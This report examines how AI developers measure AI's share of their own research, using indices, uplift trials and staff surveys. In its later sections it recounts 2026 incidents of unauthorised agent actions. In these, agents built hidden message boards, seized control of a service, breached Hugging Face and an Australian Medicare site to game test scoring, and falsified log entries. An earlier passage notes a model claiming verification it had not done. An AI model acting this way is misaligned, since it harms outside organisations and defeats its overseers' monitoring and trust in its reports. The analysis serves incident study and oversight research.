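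By the time it assessed Opus 5, Anthropic was relying on daily use and its measures of the pace of progress, without examples of what had gone wrong in its own AI research. It had a reasonable case for doing less, since it judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 in this field and may omit expensive investigations for models that don't advance the frontier. But readers who wanted to know why staff thought Opus 5 fell short had to look elsewhere, for example at its failed protein-design runs.

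Anthropic also said it would have expected more signs of employees adopting Opus 5 if the model had been a big practical advance on Mythos 5. This evidence is useful because employees can't easily exaggerate or play down their views through how much they use a model, though adoption also depends on habit, cost and how well a model fits existing tools.

A small change in wording may also matter. Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling in June, and as "short of" one in July. The company may only have been editing the sentence, but readers have to study such details because it keeps most of the underlying measurements private for competitive reasons.

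The verdict was much the same in the August Risk Report and for Opus 5.5 in September. A verdict in this form can stay the same for months while the models take over more of the work.

### Models as the raters

On 17 September, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index can show gradual change, and its ratings come from models instead of staff.

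The Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all by itself.

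IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made its estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rater assigned the automation levels.

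By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The large rise in the share of tasks above the AL4 line, from 1% in February to 26% in August, does not mean that a typical task became 26 times more automated. Many tasks may have moved from just below the line to just above it. If the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, an increase of about 1.7 standard deviations in the average would produce this rise.

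The meaning of "26% of the work" also depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 tasks that each take four hours. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but about 8% of the hours.

The Index covers far more of the company's work than a survey of 18 people does, and Anthropic can repeat it without taking up much staff time. It doesn't depend on whether employees feel proud of their own ideas or nervous about giving an alarming answer. Anthropic can also give the same records to a newer rater to see whether the company's work has changed or only how the rater judges it.

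But the rater relies on what people and programs wrote down. An AI agent leaves a record of every command, while a researcher who spends a morning deciding that an experiment isn't worth running may leave one line in Slack, or nothing. The Index could therefore overstate Claude's share and miss the tacit knowledge that staff use to choose problems and recognise bad results. An employee can say in an interview that Claude wrote all the code for a project but that its first three plans were useless, while a rater reading the final documents might see only the code.

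Using Claude to judge Claude adds a risk of shared errors. If the working model claims to have verified something it hasn't, as Mythos 5 sometimes did, a related model may accept the claim. The February figure is mildly reassuring because a rater that put fewer than 1% of tasks at AL4 was not awarding that grade freely, assuming Anthropic used the same method for both months. A better check would be to have the people who did 200 randomly chosen tasks rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. The disagreements would probably be more instructive than the overall score.

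The Index also can't show whether the work was good or whether progress sped up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes other measures that could help, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital. If Claude has taken the lead on a quarter of the tasks, researchers should be spending fewer hours on them.

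Anthropic increasingly needs measures like these because its staff see a shrinking share of what its models do. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. An officer who relies on conversations with employees will hear mainly about work that an employee has looked at.

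Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that earlier in September OpenAI had given an update on its own efforts to automate research.

Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to its own employees' access. These evaluators could rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks themselves. They could also interview the people behind the Mythos Preview advances and say publicly whether they agree that AI gave no significant help, without revealing what the advances were.

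## How accurate staff are about what AI does for their work

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company used this figure when it judged that the model was not doubling the pace of its progress. Researchers call such a gain "uplift", meaning how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. To estimate their own uplift, employees have to imagine how much they would have done without AI. A 2025 experiment showed that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

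### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and they earned $150 an hour.

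| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After the study, the programmers believed that AI had cut the time for a ten-hour job to eight hours, but allowing AI had actually increased it to nearly 12 hours on average.

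They had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They misjudged only the difference that AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task.

The programmers would not have discovered their mistake quickly from experience. Each did about 15 tasks. If the standard deviation of task length equals the average, which is plausible for a mix of small fixes and larger features, a programmer who compares eight tasks done with AI and seven done without it has a margin of error about as large as an average task. That is too large to detect a 20% difference in either direction. The researchers could look for one because they pooled 246 tasks and adjusted for how hard the programmers expected each to be.

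Recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. This accounts for some of the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster than it was. The programmers had also built up undocumented knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older software. This knowledge made them fast without AI, and several complained that the model lacked it, which made it harder for AI to help them.

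Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings, since AI might speed up people working on small projects or unfamiliar code. The models used in the trial are also long out of date. But METR cited the trial when it doubted the answers to Anthropic's threshold survey, because a better model does not by itself correct people's mistaken beliefs about how much AI helps them.

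### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they no longer showed a slowdown. The original programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The confidence interval for the 2025 slowdown was from 2% to 39% more time.

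METR considered the new figures unreliable, and probably too low. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

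Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% overall. If she withholds those four from the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

Partly because of what these programmers told its researchers, METR thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Their reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that they valued it, but they may have valued the comfort as well as the speed. The programmers in the 2025 trial also liked their tools, and many kept using Cursor afterwards.

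Researchers have not clearly replicated the gap between belief and measurement, mainly because hardly anyone has run a suitable test. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but some of the difference may reflect real progress in the tools, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later.

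An older experiment found that people can also underrate AI's help, though it used a set exercise instead of their ordinary work. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 trial in which 95 freelance programmers were asked to build a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot finished about 56% faster, but on average they estimated the gain at only about 35%.

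### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate answer about speed can mislead, because people change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and makes changes to code. Without AI, a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five. AI cuts the code change to one hour but doesn't make documents faster to write. With or without AI, she splits an eight-hour day equally between the two.

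Before AI, she produced four documents and 0.8 of a code change in an eight-hour day. The same work would take her 4.8 hours with AI, so she is 1.67 times as fast at her old mix of tasks. She now produces four documents and four code changes a day, which would have taken her 24 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast at her new mix.

If the value of her work is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen by a factor of about 2.24, which matches neither figure. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. An engineer who says of last week's work "this would have taken me three times as long" is therefore right about the time but likely to overstate the benefit.

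The difference is largest when people do tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". With AI, an academic might build a small website in four hours that would have taken her 120 by hand. If she spends the other 36 hours of her week on work that AI doesn't affect, she appears to be 3.9 times as productive, even if few people ever visit the site.

METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical employees saved time by factors ranging from 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with Claude Code in January. The author believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower and treated these factors as a soft upper limit on it.

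### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said Claude was involved in 59% of their work and made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20% (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic checked its staff's answers against records of their work. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer per day rose by 67%. The company also used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of about ten to 21, and the number of times people stepped in per session fell from about six to about four.

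These records support what staff said about handing over harder work, but they can't confirm the 50% figure, because a log of what someone did with Claude doesn't show how long the work would have taken without it. Pull requests are closer to a measure of output, but engineers can split the same work into more of them, a weakness Becker and colleagues had pointed out in earlier studies.

Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, including exploratory work, extra tools and small repairs that people usually put off. This makes the productivity figure harder to interpret. If 27% of the assisted 59% was new, about 16% of all their work was new. An employee who produces 50% more than before, with 16% of the total being new work, has increased her output of everything else by only about 26%. The real gain in value depends on how useful the extra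 work was, which the survey did not measure.

Anthropic acknowledged METR's trial but suggested that its own staff had learned which tasks to give Claude. In interviews, staff said they kept for themselves the kinds of work AI had done badly in the trial, such as tasks that depended on unwritten knowledge of the code. This could well explain part of the difference. But METR's programmers could also choose not to use AI when they thought it would slow them down. They used it on most of the tasks where it was allowed because they believed it was helping.

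### A questionnaire that asks for a name

In the *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, Anthropic asked staff first for their name, and also for their team, when they joined and how many people reported to them. Anthropic conceded that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits because they worked for the company that makes it and knew their answers were not anonymous.

Staff could also feel pressure to understate how much AI does for them. An employee who says that Claude does most of her job may worry that the company will need fewer people like her, or will expect more from those who remain. Several interviewees wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of work. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on seniority and who reads the answers.

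The direction of any bias also depends on what the survey is for. A large gain makes the product look good in a study of how AI improves work, but a small gain is the reassuring answer when Anthropic asks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The same employee could feel some pressure to give a high figure in one survey and a low one in the other, so the company can't apply a single correction to both.

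With names, a researcher can arrange interviews, clear up odd answers and ask the same person again a year later. Removing only the name would not make the form anonymous, because in a small team the joining date alone may identify someone. An outside organisation could hold the names and pass on only coded answers, which would keep most of the benefits of collecting names.

Anthropic could also measure the effect by giving a named form to half of 132 people, chosen at random, and an anonymous form to the rest. If the answers in each group had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 12 points. That is small enough to show whether people using the named form were reporting a 30% gain as 50%.

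The answer options may also have affected the results. Staff could describe Claude's effect on their productivity as "less done than before", "no significant change" or one of six bands of improvement, from 0–20% to more than 100%. Staff whom Claude had slowed by 5% had to give the same answer as those it had slowed by half. People who are unsure often take the middle of a scale as a hint about what is normal, and here the middle was a 40% improvement. But the scale can't have determined the result, since staff used the same options for the previous year and gave a much lower average.

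### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including some of its own staff. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how much AI had sped up their tasks, and also asked three questions about the value of their work. One was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

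The median answer on speed was 3×, while the medians on the three value questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×. One would expect this gap if people were spending some of the time they saved on less valuable things, though METR had expected a larger one.

The range of answers across the value questions suggests that people found them hard. METR designed two of the questions so that their answers would match. Someone who would need two months without AI to equal last month's work should also say that, without AI, she would have produced about half as much value last month. Many people's answers to the two questions did not match. Respondents also disagreed about which version was most intuitive.

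The median respondent to METR's survey recalled a value gain of 1.3× for March 2025, reported 2× for March 2026 and expected 2.5× a year later. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that programmers in METR's trial believed they were getting at the time, though the trial measured a slowdown. Those programmers worked in an unusual setting, so the survey respondents may have been right about themselves, but the consistency of people's beliefs over time is not evidence that the beliefs are true.

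METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed a gain of at least 10× on two or more value questions. It could examine public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims about AI agents that METR found suspicious. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, although METR thought this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

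METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group it examined. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. They might instead have overcorrected, or their work might suit AI less well. If knowing about the trial does make answers more accurate, a developer could brief staff on it before surveying them, though some would then give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

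The sample has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. METR removed ten people whose answers showed many signs of carelessness or contradiction, but most of its main findings did not depend on where it set the cutoff for removing people.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work. Managers already have to decide how much it is worth paying for AI tools. They can also compare several people's output, though they are no more able than their staff to see how the team would have performed without AI.

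### From fourfold productivity to faster progress

According to METR, Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of about 130 technical staff. Anthropic asked them how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around four.

A geometric mean keeps a few very large claims from dominating the result. If four people report gains of 1x, 2x, 8x and 16x, the geometric mean is 4x, while the ordinary average is 6.75x. Nobody reported a gain of 4x, and one person reported no benefit.

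Anthropic took the result seriously and said it matched the company's experience of the model, but estimated that overall AI progress had sped up less than twofold. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and their supply of it doesn't quadruple when they code four times as fast. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity alone would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed.

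The elasticity of progress with respect to uplift measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to a gain in staff productivity. If, for illustration, this elasticity is constant, the speedup in progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power. If a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace of progress, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 4 to the power 0.19, or about 1.3. Each doubling of staff productivity would add about 14% to the pace.

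The constant elasticity is an assumption. Anthropic did not publish its formula, and the true relationship might be steep at first and then flatten as computing power becomes scarce. For example, a fourfold uplift might already make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a further tenfold rise might add less than 20%. Progress would still double at a 40-fold uplift, but at fourfold the company would be much closer to its threshold than a constant elasticity implies.

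### Redwood Research's objection

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4×" meant, because Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long staff spent answering it. Staff might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Or they might have meant the much stronger claim that the company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast. For that to be true, AI would have to help as much as making everyone's thinking, writing and meetings four times as fast, as well as their coding.

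Redwood's author thought a fourfold gain in this stronger sense very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55×. If the fourfold figure turned out to be true, the author would cut their median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

Redwood also disputed the claim that doubling progress would take a 40-fold gain. In its model, the speed of AI research is proportional to staff speed to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a fourfold gain in staff speed makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. It also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, and the result depends heavily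 on which is used.

| Model | Progress with a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, with constant elasticity | 1.3× | about 40× |
| Redwood, exponent 0.3 | 1.3× | about 21× |
| Redwood, exponent 0.55 | 1.75× | about 5.3× |
| Redwood, exponent 0.7 | 2.1× | about 3.7× |

Redwood's model gives nearly the same result as the illustration of Anthropic's estimate when the exponent is at its lowest. With the highest exponent, a true fourfold gain would more than double the pace of progress. So the company can't tell from the staff figure whether a model has crossed the threshold unless it also knows how strongly progress depends on its staff.

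Redwood and Anthropic both placed Mythos Preview below the threshold. Anthropic accepted that productivity had risen a lot, but argued that this did little to speed up overall progress. Redwood thought a given productivity gain would speed up progress more, but doubted that the gain was so large. If Redwood is right about the exponent and about the productivity gain, which it guessed was 1.55×, progress was about 1.2 times as fast. If Redwood is right about the exponent but Anthropic's staff were right about their productivity, progress in April was close to twice as fast.

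### Estimating the gain from code

Anthropic later reported that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much AI had increased research output without asking staff how productive they felt. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that their output depended equally on code and on everything else they did. If AI helped only with code, their research output would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, about 2.8.

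How well extra code can replace other work affects the result less than it might seem, and Kwa's estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about it. If extra code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding extremely productive to yield eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they would have spent more hours coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour would be enough.

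Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what the code was worth. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers seem to have written between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. After he allowed for this, and for AI helping less with important code, his estimate fell to about 1.8× to 2.1×. Some of the code may also have been barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, including one person who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He settled on about 2.5×, but some of his colleagues disagree.

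For Anthropic's staff in the first half of 2026, the estimates are about 4× from the staff, 2.5× from their code and 1.55× from Redwood's guess. They don't all measure the same thing, since Kwa counted only help with coding. But the estimate that relied entirely on self-report is the highest, as METR's trial would suggest.

### Getting more from the next survey

Despite its criticism, Redwood thinks careful surveys of employees, managers and company leaders are currently among the best ways to estimate uplift, especially for models that outsiders can't use. It wants developers to publish the exact question and say how much weight they give the answers. Ideally, an outside organisation would ask the same questions at several companies.

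Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a random sample. Those employees would be less likely to misunderstand the question. But people who have spent a long time thinking about AI forecasts may share assumptions, and a developer that surveyed only them could wrongly believe they had reached the same answers independently. It could survey both groups and publish the results separately.

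Even with better questions, staff would still have to guess how they would have worked without AI. METR has suggested asking people how much money they would want in return for losing access for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. Many employees would presumably refuse, as the programmers did in its second trial, so METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay. A developer could try this for a few days on a hundred ordinary tasks and ask staff to estimate AI's effect before and after. It would then have some idea how far to discount their next answers about a similar model.

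## The unauthorised agent actions of 2026: who knew, and when

In 2026, several developers discovered that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks using tools such as a web browser.) They found out weeks or months late, even though a developer can usually look up what its agents did in the logs kept by the software that runs them.

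OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. In June, an OpenAI agent had obtained unpublished statistics from a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed that one of its models had taken an unauthorised action in a May test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

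| Delay | Length | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: from the first sign that staff noticed (about 26 May) to OpenAI tracing the attack to its agents (20 July) | 55 days | Staff saw signs, but those leading the response did not learn of them or did not grasp them |
| Medicare: from the access (18 June) to OpenAI learning of it (August) | 44–74 days | Nobody looked |
| Medicare: from OpenAI learning of it to telling the government (10 September) | 10–40 days | Known but not disclosed |
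| Anthropic: from the earliest breaches (April) to disclosure (30 July) | 3–4 months | Probably nobody looked |
| Google: from the test (May) to confirmation (September) | 3–5 months | Unclear |

The two Medicare delays total 84 days. The length of each is uncertain because news reports of OpenAI's testimony don't give the day in August when the company found out.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

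In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack back to May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it in a software service that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

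OpenAI had given a different impression three weeks earlier. Eastland reported in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that, according to a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, the message boards had gone undetected. That may have been true of the first notes, but anyone relying on that account would have thought OpenAI knew nothing until July. In the technical report, OpenAI did not identify the team that noticed the board in May or say whom that team told.

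On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. Perhaps the alert seemed normal, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. But tracing the activity to the test identified the agents responsible and didn't show whether they were staying within its limits. As with the Challenger launch, even a small chance of serious harm could have justified a short delay to find out.

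The agents' activity overloaded the shared service on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware at the time of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication, but responders had found the board eight days before.

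OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had fixed a fault in the software, but the agents still looked for ways to contact each other, and on 8 July they set up a new board. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), several OpenAI researchers described this behaviour as a general tendency of the models involved since at least May. They said this after the attack and may have recognised the tendency only in hindsight. But if any of them knew of it in early July, they could have warned that closing one board would probably lead to another.

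The delay also affected what the models learned. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, training of a new, highly persistent model began on 11 June, 16 days after the internal team's sighting. The model had access to the board during training, and agents running it later did most of the attacking. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as the run went on. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the use of models for coding inside the company, rather than training and tests.

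### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

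Each company held part of the evidence. If they had compared records on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days sooner, though Hugging Face may not yet have identified the server. OpenAI also had reason to be suspicious by then, because less than two weeks earlier it had found that its agents had taken over one of its internal services. In its technical report, OpenAI did not mention anyone who made the connection before 20 July.

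OpenAI was somewhat lucky to find out when it did. The activity that triggered the 19 July alert had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face traced the attack back to the company.

### Warnings that executives received

Two OpenAI employees had raised a broader concern months before the attack. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that the employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the messages. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

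Their concern was well founded. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running during the hacking tests in which the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The quoted passage doesn't show whether the two employees had those tests in mind.

The executives already had the warning and put the schedule first, so better questionnaires would not have helped. Google's reviewers and Thiokol's engineers also stated their objections to people who could overrule them. If executives had to record why they rejected such a warning, an investigator could later find out whether they had weighed the risk or only the deadline.

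In November, Reuters reported that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board over several years. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), includes the concern that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. OpenAI says it regularly checks the security of its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

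After an accident, it is easy to find someone who predicted it, because a large company receives many warnings. Journalists have little reason to report the ones that came to nothing. How much weight the emails deserve, like the complaints from GPT-4o's testers, depends on how often similar warnings had proved right. OpenAI could check this in its own correspondence.

### Medicare

OpenAI discovered the Medicare access while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its agent had been looking for answers during a test, and OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records. The company informed the government by emailing a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public later in September.

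OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

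The victim of a breach can often supply facts that the developer lacks. OpenAI understood the Hugging Face attack within hours of asking about the credentials, because Hugging Face had records that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI waited to learn more before it contacted the Australian government, which delayed asking the people who could check the other side of the connection. Waiting for the facts does make some sense, because early claims about what a model has done are often wrong, as Anthropic found when it checked the discoveries that staff had credited to Mythos Preview.

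The government was also unlikely to find out on its own. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. He told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. OpenAI had recently reported a separate breach to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

### Anthropic and Google

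Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which had presumably contained evidence of the earliest breaches since April. An employee may have noticed something at the time, but there is no public evidence of it.

Anthropic later ran a similar search for breaches of Australian government websites. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no breaches.

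A search that finds no breach is more reassuring if it was likely to detect any breach that had happened. Suppose there was a 30% chance that one breach had happened. If the search would detect it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 8%. If the search would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 23%. A developer can estimate the detection rate by planting invented breaches among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

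When a developer finds old breaches, it has reason to trust its earlier risk assessments less. If an assessment relied on there being no known incidents, the incidents were unknown partly because nobody had looked for them.

Google's confirmation came about four months after the test, following a press report, and doesn't show how long its staff had known. Those months could include time when no one had noticed, time when staff knew and said nothing, or both.

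### Searching the logs

OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. In October it was using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

Investigators can estimate how many incidents such a review has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 60 incidents and the second finds 50, including 40 of the first team's. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's incidents. If it has also found two-thirds of all incidents, there are about 75 in total. Together the teams have found 70, so about five remain. This works only if the searches are independent. Two teams that use the same model to read the logs will tend to miss the same incidents and so underestimate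 the number remaining.

Logs can also be wrong if agents can alter them. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received from OpenAI contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI said that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records had affected the logs available to its monitors. The two organisations may have been describing different records, but OpenAI should explain the difference, because its new monitoring depends on those logs.

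### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which would have cost about $400,000.

The visit was originally planned for two days. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI later gave them a second, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. Over the extra days they corrected some of their mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, but learned on their third visit that it was an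 agent's name.

OpenAI and METR also explained the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because many of them had been given impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scorer. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers, which would do little to stop an agent that already has an answer and is trying to find out how it will be scored.

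The investigators could not read all this material themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. It also thought it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without them.

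OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its earlier incidents, safeguards and investigation process. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They asked the nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data, but not about which employees had seen the warning signs. As a result, no outsider has published an independent account of who at OpenAI knew what before the attack.

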